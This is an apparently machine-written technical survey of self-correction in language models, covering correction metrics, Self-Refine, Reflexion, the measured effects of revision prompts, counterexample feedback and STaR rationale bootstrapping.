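# Training language models to correct their own attempts: rationale bootstrapping, reinforcement learning over repeated attempts, and critique training

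## What counts as self-correction and how it is measured

In research on large language models, self-correction means getting a model to learn from its own wrong answers or to repair them. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each from a probability distribution shaped by its training. It often fails a problem on one try and solves it on another, which suggests that it has some ability it does not reliably use. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to exploit this by retraining a model on its own worked solutions that reached the right answer, using reinforcement learning to reward improvement from one attempt to the next, or training the model to write criticism of answers.

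Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) give a short example of self-correction in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The problem is to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves remainder 2. The model's first solution correctly replaces the product with 4 · 6 · 8 = 192, but then states that 192 leaves remainder 1 instead of 3. The model is then told that the solution might contain an error due to a lack of understanding of the question, and that it should correct the error if there is one. The second solution reduces the 8 to 1 before multiplying, gets 24, and correctly answers 3.

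The model receives this same instruction after both right and wrong solutions, so the wording doesn't indicate whether the solution was wrong. The cause suggested in the instruction is also incorrect, since the error was in the arithmetic. The model may have found the bad step, or it may have solved the problem again and had better luck. A single example can't distinguish between these explanations, which is why the measurements below matter.

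### Three questions that sort the methods

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) sorts the early work by five criteria, including where the feedback comes from and when it arrives. Three questions are enough to distinguish the methods covered here.

Correction can happen during training or while the model is in use. During training, a wrong answer can lead to a change in the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, and the user later sees a single answer that may be better as a result. In use, the weights stay fixed and the model revises an answer it has already written. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues use "self-correction" only for revision in use. Their definition excludes STaR, which retrains a model on its own successful reasoning, while Pan and colleagues list it as correction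 at training time. Some methods do both by changing the weights so that the model will revise better in use.

In intrinsic self-correction, the model gets no outside information about whether its attempt failed. With external feedback, it receives a test result, an error message or a success signal from another source. A bare score shows only that the answer failed, while an error message may also show where. Kamoi and colleagues class experiments that consult the correct answers during revision as unrealistic, because a real user doesn't have them. An experimenter who requests a revision only after wrong answers is also using the correct answers, since the request tells the model that it failed. This selection also makes it impossible for a revision to spoil a right answer. During training, however, the correct answers are usually available. Kumar and colleagues assume an automatic checker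 during training and none afterwards. Each method therefore has to be classified separately by the feedback it uses in training and in use after training.

Training can reward a model for writing answers, rationales, reflections or critiques, or teach it to imitate examples of them. In the remainder problem, the answer is "3", and the rationale is the working that leads to it. A reflection is a note for the next attempt, such as "reduce each factor before multiplying". A critique assesses a particular solution, such as "the product is right, but 192 leaves remainder 3". A model that gets better at writing one of these does not necessarily get better at writing the others.

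### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a collection of example texts and makes the model more likely to produce them. Write π_θ(y|x) for the probability that a model with weights θ writes the text y after the prompt x. Training then lowers the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

where D is the collection and the symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over it. Nothing in the formula refers to right or wrong. Whoever assembled D did all the judging, and the training imitates whatever is there, mistakes included.

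Reinforcement learning (RL) starts without example answers. The model writes its own, and a checker gives each one a reward r, which in most of this work is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then simply the model's accuracy. To raise it, trainers commonly use a policy gradient, "policy" being the RL term for the model in training. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the idea to one line, which for a whole answer reads

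$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make answer y more likely. The factor A, called the advantage, measures how far y's reward is above or below the average. Suppose a model answers one problem eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. The update therefore makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

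The two kinds of training are closely related. If the raw reward replaces A, wrong answers contribute nothing to the update and correct answers get full weight. The update is then the same as SFT on the model's own correct answers, provided the current version of the model generated them.

RL can also pull a model a long way from where it began, towards odd text that happens to score well. A common safeguard subtracts a penalty from the reward:

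$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right].$$

Here π_ref is a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before RL. The KL divergence is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over texts the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior diverges, and β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. Lambert notes that many recipes for training reasoning models now omit the penalty. It is still useful in correction training, where a trainer can apply it to keep the first attempt close to the reference model while leaving the second free to change.

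Finally, methods differ in where their training text comes from. On-policy data comes from the current model, so the trainer has to keep sampling as the weights change. Fixed data comes from people, another model, or an earlier stage of the same model. Some methods fall in between, such as those that sample new data at the start of each pass through the problems.

The source of the training text also matters. In experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that SFT on fixed data eroded unrelated skills more than RL did, even when the starting model had written that data itself. Using fresh samples on each pass removed much of the damage. RL also differs from SFT in that it makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested which difference mattered and attribute the reduced forgetting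 to on-policy sampling. Both papers study forgetting, but a fixed set of wrong first attempts may also limit how well a model learns correction, because it records the mistakes of an older model. As training changes the model, it starts to make different mistakes, and skill at repairing the old ones may not carry over.

### Measuring correction over two attempts

Give a model a set of problems, record its first attempts, ask for a revision of each, and record the second. Kumar and colleagues define five quantities on such a record. Accuracy@t1 and Accuracy@t2 are the shares of problems that the model gets right on the first and second attempt. Δ^{i→c} is the share that go from incorrect to correct, and Δ^{c→i} the share that go from correct to incorrect. The correction gain is

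$$\Delta(t1,t2) = \text{Accuracy@t2} - \text{Accuracy@t1} = \Delta^{i\to c} - \Delta^{c\to i}.$$

The two forms agree because a problem that stays right or stays wrong adds nothing to the difference.

Second-attempt accuracy is what users care about, but on its own it is a poor measure of self-correction. In an invented example with 100 problems, two different training programmes start from the same model weights.

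| | Right at first | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right at second | Correction gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 5 | 8 | 47 | −3 |
| After programme A | 65 | 0 | 0 | 65 | 0 |
| After programme B | 50 | 18 | 3 | 65 | +15 |

Both programmes raise second-attempt accuracy from 47 to 65. Programme A does so by improving the first attempts, and its model now gives the same answer twice, so it corrects nothing. It no longer makes the five repairs that the original model made, but its correction gain still rises from −3 to 0 because it also stops changing right answers to wrong ones. Researchers use the term "behavior collapse" when a model trained to correct itself learns to leave its first answer almost unchanged. The collapse is visible only in the two transition columns.

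A gain near zero can also hide changes that nearly cancel out. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) compared revisions by 29 openly available models. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school arithmetic problems, OLMo-3-7B had the same 533 answers right before and after revision. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, but it had corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 right ones to wrong.

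The size of the gain depends heavily on how many first attempts were right. Zhang makes this explicit with two conditional rates. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that the revision repairs, and the harm rate is the share of initially right answers that it breaks:

$$\Delta(t1,t2) = (1-\text{Accuracy@t1})\times\text{recovery} - \text{Accuracy@t1}\times\text{harm}.$$

Two of his cases show how much the weights in this formula matter. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, both repaired 35.0% of their wrong answers. The 8B model broke 19.1% of its right answers and the 70B model only 5.4%, yet the 8B model gained 25.5 points and the 70B model lost 1.1. The 70B model began with 2,921 right answers out of 3,270, so even at that low rate it broke 159 answers while repairing 122. Strong models have many right answers to break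 and few wrong ones to repair. If the gain from revision falls after training, the reason may only be that fewer wrong answers remained to fix.

Other papers use different names for these rates. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, call the recovery rate a "critique score" and report a "confidence level", which is one minus the harm rate. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) uses "correction rate" and "misjudgment rate". *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) also reports "flip rates", but as shares of all answers. The 44 answers that Llama-3.1-8B changed from right to wrong are 19.1% of its initially right answers but 3.3% of all its answers, so the denominator is worth checking before comparing two papers.

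The low starting score is another reason to question the 25.5-point gain. The model got only 17.4% of the problems right at first, whereas Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% for the slightly older Llama3-8B-Instruct on the same benchmark. Something in the set-up probably lowered this first score, so that part of the gain came from answers the model could have given straight away. Kamoi and colleagues found this problem often enough in earlier studies to insist that tests of correction start from "best-possible initial responses", meaning the best first answers that the model and its available tools can give.

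Finally, a model can repair wrong answers by luck. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 problems, and on its second attempt it ignores the first and starts over. On average it turns 25 wrong answers right and 25 right answers wrong, so the average gain is zero. The same is true for any chance of success, as long as the second attempt is a fresh draw from the same distribution as the first.

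### Pass@k and the need to recognise success

Another measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. It counts wrong answers that a later attempt happens to correct, but ignores right answers that a later attempt changes to wrong ones. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is then averaged over all problems. The model that starts over each time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@2 of 75%, though its second answers are no better than its first.

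Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex programming model, gave the standard way to estimate it. Sample n answers to a problem, with n at least k, count the c that are correct, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. With ten samples of which two are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the formula assumes the samples are drawn independently. A self-correcting model breaks that assumption because it sees its first attempt when it writes the second. Pass@2 can therefore serve as a comparison for such a model, but it does not describe the model's sequential attempts.

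Pass@k also assumes that something picks out the right answer once it has appeared. Chen and colleagues describe this selector as an oracle that already knows the tests. In their experiments, a version of Codex solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with a single sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when the unit tests were used to choose among them, and 44.5% when the sample with the highest average log-probability per token was chosen. The candidates were the same in both cases, so the 33-point gap comes entirely from how well each method identified correct samples.

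Training can raise pass@1 while reducing the number of problems the model can solve at least once in many tries. For this reason, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting pass@k for up to 256 samples.

How closely pass@k reflects performance in practice depends on the task. A programmer may have tests to run, which serve as the oracle. If nobody knows the answer to a mathematics question, a system has to choose among the samples by a vote or with a reward model, a separate model trained to score answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that such methods stopped improving before 100 samples and solved a smaller share of problems than the share with at least one correct sample. A model that revises its own work without feedback also has to judge without an oracle whether to keep its answer.

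## Asking a model to correct itself without further training

The first widely used methods of self-correction used prompts and did not change the model's weights. Two methods from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, set the pattern for most later work. In both, a model comments on its own answer and then tries again. The main difference is that only Reflexion depends on a signal from outside the model.

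### Self-Refine and Reflexion

In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a single model answers a question, gives feedback on its answer, and then uses the feedback to revise the answer. Each step has its own prompt, and the revision prompt includes the question, the answer and the feedback. The feedback and revision steps can then repeat. The model's feedback can be mistaken, marking a wrong step as correct or a correct step as wrong.

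Self-Refine helped most on tasks where quality is a matter of preference. In its original results, which *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reproduces, judges preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue replies to its first versions in 74.6% of comparisons. The gains on reasoning tasks were much smaller. A model can make a reply warmer or more detailed without finding any error in it, but to correct a wrong sum it has to change the faulty step.

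This loop uses no outside information unless the person writing the feedback prompt adds some. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found such added information behind Self-Refine's results on CommonGen-Hard, a test of writing text that uses a given list of concepts. Madaan and colleagues had reported a rise from 44.0 to 67.0, but their feedback prompt described the task more fully than their first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and revising them with the original feedback prompts lowered the score to 75.1.

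Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, is a method for agents, which act in an environment over many steps. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) describes its parts. A language model, the actor, runs one episode of the task, and an evaluator returns success or failure. After a failure, a reflector (usually the same model with a different prompt) reads the record of the episode and writes a reflection, such as "I looked up the film's director, but the question was about its composer". The program saves this text in a memory and adds it to the actor's prompt for the next episode. Shinn and colleagues called this "verbal reinforcement learning", although the weights never change and the agent's learning is stored only in the saved text.

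The evaluator supplies the outside information. In Reflexion's question-answering experiments, the evaluator compared the agent's answer with the correct one. The loop therefore stopped as soon as the agent was right, and the model reflected only on answers that the evaluator had marked wrong.

A model can be told correctly that it failed and still write an unhelpful reflection. Zhou ran Reflexion with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 100 questions that require combining facts from several passages. With free-text reflections, the agent solved 50% of them. When Zhou forced each reflection into a fixed format with five error categories, it solved 38%. In 96 of the 100 first reflections, the model attributed the failure to the formatting of its answer, and on 58 questions it repeated the same formatting error until it ran out of tries. Some of those diagnoses may have been correct, since Zhou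 reports that strict string matching rejected answers because of surface symbols.

### What happened without the correct answers

Huang and colleagues tested how much of the reported success depended on knowing which answers were wrong. They used three question sets on which earlier papers had reported large gains: GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, CommonSenseQA's five-option questions, and 100 HotpotQA questions, which the models had to answer from memory. Each model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again given the review, for at most two rounds. They tested GPT-3.5 on the full sets and the other models on 200 random questions from each of the two larger sets.

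The experiment tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under two conditions. With labels, the program checked each answer against the correct one and prompted the model to revise only wrong answers. Without labels, the program prompted the model to review every answer, and the model could keep or change it without being told whether it was correct. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Questions | First answer | One revision | Two revisions | With labels |
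|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama-2-70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

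On HotpotQA, labels raised GPT-4 from 49 to 59, while two revisions without them lowered it to 43.

The gains with labels are also less impressive when compared with random guessing. If the first answer to a five-option question is wrong, two different guesses among the other four options will include the right one half the time. Guessing this way whenever GPT-3.5's first answer was wrong would give 87.9% accuracy on CommonSenseQA, compared with the 89.7% that the model reached by reviewing its work. For GPT-4, guessing would give 91.0%, while the model reached only 85.5%.

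Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculated how many of GPT-4's GSM8K answers could have changed in each direction during the first revision, which lowered its score from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so the model corrected between zero and nine and changed between eight and 17 from right to wrong. With labels, it could not make a right answer wrong, so the rise to 195 means that it corrected exactly four.

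Revision also requires extra calls to the model, which a user could instead use to generate independent answers and take a majority vote, a method known as self-consistency. Huang and colleagues compared voting with multi-agent debate, a different kind of correction in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read one another's answers and revise their own, using the same number of responses for each method. On GSM8K, one round of debate used six responses and reached 83.2%, while a vote over six independent responses reached 85.3%. With nine responses each, debate reached 83.0% and voting 88.2%. The comparison is even less favorable for a single model revising its own answer. One revision takes three calls and left GPT-3.5 at 75.1%, whereas a vote over three answers reached 82.5%, though with an earlier version of GPT-3.5.

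### Neutral prompts and the conditions for success

In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) blamed the failures on the prompt wording and temperature used in the experiments. Asking a model to "find problems" with an answer suggests that the answer has some. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 gave up a correct answer (a snake in tall grass is in a field) after such a request, but kept it when asked to verify the answer. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At zero, the model should always pick the most probable token, so chance no longer adds to the changes between its first and second answers.

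With neutral prompts and zero temperature, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.92% to 76.00% after it reviewed its answers, or to 76.49% when the prompt asked it to give its reasons before its verdict. If Liu and colleagues used the same 1,221 questions as Huang and colleagues, these are gains of one and seven questions. In another condition, the model first answered without written reasoning, then reasoned during the review, and its score rose from 75.35% to 75.92%. It also scored 75.92% when it reasoned in its first answer, so the gain seems to come from the reasoning that the first prompt had left out.

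Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at zero temperature with a prompt telling the models to assume that the answer could be either correct or incorrect, and accuracy still fell. The mildest wording they tried, which only asked the model to verify its answer and explain, lowered GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K from 91.5% to 91.0%. More recently, Zhang compared five revision instructions across 11 open models on the yes/no questions of BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy. The neutral instruction lowered it the least, and the more forceful ones added more newly wrong answers than newly corrected ones. Neutral wording limits the damage, but there is little evidence that it improves accuracy enough to be useful.

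Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the literature up to 2024 to find when correction had worked. They found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself on general tasks using feedback it had been prompted to write. The exceptions were tasks that are well suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers break down into parts the model can check one at a time. Correction also worked when reliable feedback came from outside the model, for instance from running code, and when researchers had fine-tuned models for it on large amounts of data. They identify producing feedback as the bottleneck, since models can often act on good feedback.

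### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Those experiments used models that are now several generations old, and newer results are more mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* used its benchmark, CorrectBench, to test a range of correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets, and averaged the scores over several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Self-Refine raised the average score by 5.3 points on GSM8K, 6.7 on MATH (competition problems) and 22.1 on GPQA (hard science questions).

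First answers on GPQA averaged 18.6%, which is below the score of about 25% expected from random guessing, since GPQA questions normally offer four options. This suggests that something other than reasoning went wrong, such as answers in a form that the scorer couldn't read. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) measured this effect in small and mid-sized models by separating changes between two readable answers from changes in whether an answer was readable. Almost the entire difference between apparent gains and apparent losses came from readability. The part due to reasoning was small and hardly varied.

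CorrectBench also tested Reflexion with and without external tools. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.0% with tools and fell to 69.5% without them. The benchmark's average gain of 2.8 points on HotpotQA excludes the version without tools, and would be 0.8 points if it were included. A single pass with step-by-step reasoning scored 92.0% on GSM8K, slightly above Self-Refine's 91.7%, but the same prompt lowered the score on programming problems by 12.6 points. DeepSeek-V3, whose training included examples of verification and reflection, scored about the same after correction as before on most sets.

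Zhang's larger survey of open models found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models and found that the kind of task mattered at least as much. The clearest gains were on Boolean satisfiability, where the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, clause by clause. On these problems, revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without making any right answer wrong, and it removed about two thirds of the errors on average across the five models.

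The same model behaved very differently on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5% after revision, even though it abandoned 77% of its initially correct answers. It had so few correct answers to lose that its corrections slightly outnumbered its losses. Stav and colleagues compared revision only with the first answer, so their results don't show whether using the extra calls for a vote would have raised accuracy more.

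Strong models may also have less to gain because they check their work before they answer (see "Correction within a single chain of reasoning"). In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), two models reviewed their own program drafts. The review helped GPT-5.5 but not Claude Opus 4.7. Before any review, Claude had spent an average of 86 seconds per task, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5. The paper attributes the result to Claude having already caught most of the errors that can be found by reading the code.

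### Finding an error and repairing it

A model can fail to correct an answer because it doesn't notice the error or because it can't fix it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) separates these causes by placing an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output. A model that fixes the error only when it is in the user's message must know how to fix it. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. It also appeared in leading closed models, and models caught some of their own natural errors when these were presented as someone else's text. These results support Kamoi and colleagues' view that feedback is the bottleneck.

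However, models that detect more of their errors don't always repair more of them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured detection and repair separately in three older models. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and the Claude model only 10%, yet both repaired errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. A model that repairs answers it doesn't flag as wrong is probably solving the problem again from scratch. The paper suggests that the DeepSeek model's remaining errors were "deeper" and so harder to fix. That is plausible, because a stronger model has already solved the easy problems, but it also means that each model's repair rate is measured on a different set of problems.

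False alarms matter as much as missed errors. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) let models decide after each round whether to accept an answer or keep correcting it. The models failed to recognise many right answers and eventually changed them to wrong ones, so repeated correction did more harm than good.

Zhang tested a separate classifier that used features of the first response, such as the model's confidence, to decide whether to request a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the classifier raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on the causal questions, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the classifier produced none of that gain. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the saved records aren't enough to confirm that the test data stayed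 separate from the data used for fitting.

### Where repeated correction leads

A simple model shows what happens if the revisions continue. Let a(t) be the share of problems that are right after t revisions, p the recovery rate (wrong answers fixed) and q the harm rate (right answers spoiled). If p and q stay the same in every round, then

$$a(t+1) = a(t)(1-q) + (1-a(t))\,p.$$

Accuracy stops changing when the answers fixed balance the answers spoiled, which happens at

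$$a^* = \frac{p}{p+q}.$$

Subtracting this limit from both sides of the first equation gives a(t) − a* = (1 − p − q)^t (a(0) − a*), so each round multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − p − q. The starting accuracy affects the intermediate values but not the limit.

Kumar and colleagues measured how well Gemini 1.5 Flash revised its answers on MATH before they trained it with their method, SCoRe. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% because the model corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of all problems but replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8%. Dividing by the shares that were wrong and right at first gives p = 4.6/47.4 ≈ 0.097 and q = 15.8/52.6 ≈ 0.30. The limit is 0.097/0.397, or about 24%. At these rates, further revisions would take accuracy to about 35%, then 31%, and on towards 24%. Kumar and colleagues told the model that there might be an error, which is the kind of wording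 Liu and colleagues warn about, so a neutral prompt might have given a lower q.

The limit, p/(p+q), is also the break-even point for a single revision: on average, revising helps if accuracy is below it and hurts if accuracy is above it. Reitich writes the condition for revising to help as p > q·a/(1−a), where a is accuracy. At 75% accuracy, the chance of fixing a wrong answer must be more than three times the chance of spoiling a right one, and at 95% more than 19 times. The limit can vary widely by task, even for the same model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Stav and colleagues' counts give p ≈ 0.74 and q = 0 on the satisfiability problems, for a limit of 100%. On a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, p ≈ 0.20 and q ≈ 0.38, for a limit of 34%, just under the model's starting score of 35%.

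Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula. They estimated p and q from one round of revision and used them to predict five rounds, for eight models on eight datasets. The predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. They call the limit an upper bound, which is correct for a model that starts below it, but the limit would be a lower bound for Gemini on MATH.

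The assumption of constant rates is easier to defend for one question than for a whole dataset. Yang and colleagues show the model only its latest answer in each round, so the chances of fixing or spoiling the answer to a given question don't depend on the round. The average rates over many questions can still change. In a hypothetical set of 100 problems, the model gets 40 easy ones right at first and never spoils them. It gets 20 of the other 60 right at first, and in each round it fixes wrong answers to these 60 with probability p = 0.2 and spoils right ones with probability q = 0.6. The first round spoils 12 of the set's 60 right answers and fixes 8 of its 40 wrong ones, so both pooled rates are 0.2, which predicts a limit of 50%. The true limit is 55%, because the easy problems always stay right. The 24% predicted for Gemini may be too low for the same reason.

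Other measurements also suggest that the rates change from round to round. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that in open-ended answers, revisions turned right answers wrong at a higher rate in later rounds, while in multiple-choice questions, wrong first answers rarely changed. GPT-4-Turbo's GSM8K scores in the table above, 91.5, then 88.0, then 90.0, don't fit any constant p and q. With constant rates, scores can fall and then rise only if p + q exceeds 1, and rates that high would have changed far more answers in the first round. The rise is only four questions out of 200, though, so it may be noise.

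### Concrete feedback from outside

Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, varied only the feedback a model received after a failure. Each task was to turn a description into a regular expression, a pattern that accepts some strings of characters and rejects others. A program tested each pattern on 12 strings it should accept and 12 it should reject. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had up to four turns on each of 30 tasks.

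| Feedback after a failed turn | Tasks solved, of 30 | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt only) | 5 (17%) | 1.00 |
| Generic request to self-correct | 8 (27%) | 2.77 |
| Number of failed tests | 7 (23%) | 2.83 |
| Up to four counterexamples | 27 (90%) | 2.53 |

A counterexample here is a string that the pattern wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected, so it indicates whether to tighten or loosen the pattern. The generic condition was not fully intrinsic, because the program requested a revision only after a failure, which signaled that the pattern was wrong. Even with that signal, the model solved only three more tasks than it did with a single attempt.

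The study is small, with 30 tasks and one model, but the gap is too large for chance. The 95% intervals are roughly 73% to 98% for counterexamples and 12% to 46% for the generic request. A bigger concern is that the counterexamples came from the same 24 strings used to judge success, so the model saw part of the test. In a longer run it passed all 30 tasks, but further probing and repair left only 23 patterns (77%) with no known errors. Some descriptions were also ambiguous. For "lower-case letter or letter, seven or more times", the model accepted any string containing seven letters in a row, while the intended pattern allowed only letters. In a case like this, the counterexample clarifies the task, which self-review could not do.

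Detailed feedback doesn't always lead to a repair. *CCTU* (2026) gave models specific reports of the rules they had broken while using software tools. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors, no other model reached 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19%. In programming, *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) fed raw error messages back to seven models and found that failed assertions were the hardest errors to repair, because they show that a result is wrong but not which part of the reasoning caused it. Whether repairing a program worked better than starting over depended on the model.

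*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over ten rounds of program repair and found that 53% of the total improvement came in the first round. A failed program was 36 times more likely to be repaired if another of the model's first samples had already solved the same task. Most repairs therefore came on problems the model could already solve by sampling again. Among the programs that were never repaired, about 38% stayed the same through all ten attempts when the model saw only the latest critique, and about 49% did when it saw the full history of its attempts.

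## STaR: learning from rationales that reach the right answer

Prompting a model to correct itself leaves its weights unchanged, so nothing it works out on one problem carries over to the next. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned some of that work into training data in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. The model writes a rationale for every problem in a training set, and the trainer fine-tunes it on the rationales that ended in the right answer. When the model fails a problem, it receives the correct answer and writes a rationale that leads there, a step Zelikman and colleagues call rationalization.

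The method needs a pretrained model, a large set of problems with correct answers, and about ten worked examples. It doesn't need worked solutions, which are expensive to collect, for the other problems.

### The training loop

Each round has five steps.

1. The program puts the worked examples in front of each training problem, and the model writes a rationale and an answer.
2. The program keeps the rationale if the answer matches the correct one.
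3. For each problem that the model got wrong, the program asks again with the correct answer marked in the question. It keeps the new rationale if the model ends on the marked answer.
4. The program deletes the mark, so these examples look as if the model had needed no hint.
5. The trainer fine-tunes the original pretrained model on everything kept. The resulting model writes the rationales in the next round.

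The rounds continue until accuracy levels off. Each round starts training from the original model, which is meant to avoid overfitting. As a result, a round influences the next one only through the rationales its model writes.

One of the paper's questions asks "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?" and offers a mouth, a grocery cart, a supermarket, a fruit basket and a fruit market. Suppose the model chooses the fruit basket, because baskets hold fruit. The filter rejects this attempt, and the program asks again with "(CORRECT)" written after "grocery cart". The model now writes that the answer should be the place where groceries go before checkout, that a grocery cart fits best, and that the answer is therefore grocery cart. The training example contains the question without the mark, followed by this rationale and answer. (The failed attempt is invented here. Zelikman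 and colleagues use the question and its rationale as one of the worked examples that show the model how to use a hint.)

The wrong answer, "fruit basket", appears nowhere in the training data. Each example contains one question, one rationale and one answer, so none shows a mistake followed by its correction. STaR repairs failures during training but does not itself teach a model to revise its answers after training. It can raise first-attempt accuracy, but any effect on the correction gain would be a side effect. Later researchers applied the same filter to texts containing two attempts (see "Fine-tuning on examples of corrections"). V-STaR and self-distillation use failed attempts in other ways (see "Getting a training signal from failed attempts").

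### The filter as a reward

STaR's filter acts as a reward of 1 or 0. Let the model with weights θ write a rationale r and an answer ŷ for each problem x_i, whose correct answer is y_i. The expected number of right answers is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{(r,\hat y)\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat y=y_i)\right],$$

where the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. To find the direction that raises J, write the expectation as a sum over all possible texts and use the identity ∇p = p ∇log p:

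$$\nabla J=\sum_i\sum_{r,\hat y}\mathbb{1}(\hat y=y_i)\,\nabla p_\theta(r,\hat y\mid x_i)=\sum_i\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat y=y_i)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(r,\hat y\mid x_i)\right].$$

This is the policy gradient with the raw reward in place of the advantage, so following it means fine-tuning on the right answers alone.

STaR only approximates this gradient. The model decodes greedily, picking the most probable token at each step, so each problem contributes one rationale instead of a random sample. This reduces noise but leaves most possible rationales unexplored. STaR also takes many training steps on each batch, starting from the original model even though fine-tuned models generated the later batches.

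The formula also favors problems the model already solves often. If the model solves a problem with probability P, that problem contributes ∇P = P ∇log P, so a problem it solves 90% of the time gets nine times the weight of one it solves 10% of the time. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, identify this as a hidden bias in fine-tuning on filtered samples. STaR's weighting is cruder because it uses a single greedy answer, so each problem is either in the training set or left out.

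### What the hint changes

Without hints, the loop stops improving once the model solves no new training problems, because a failed problem contributes nothing to the gradient. The hint avoids this by giving the model the answer y along with the question x, so that it samples rationales r from p(r|x,y) instead of p(r|x).

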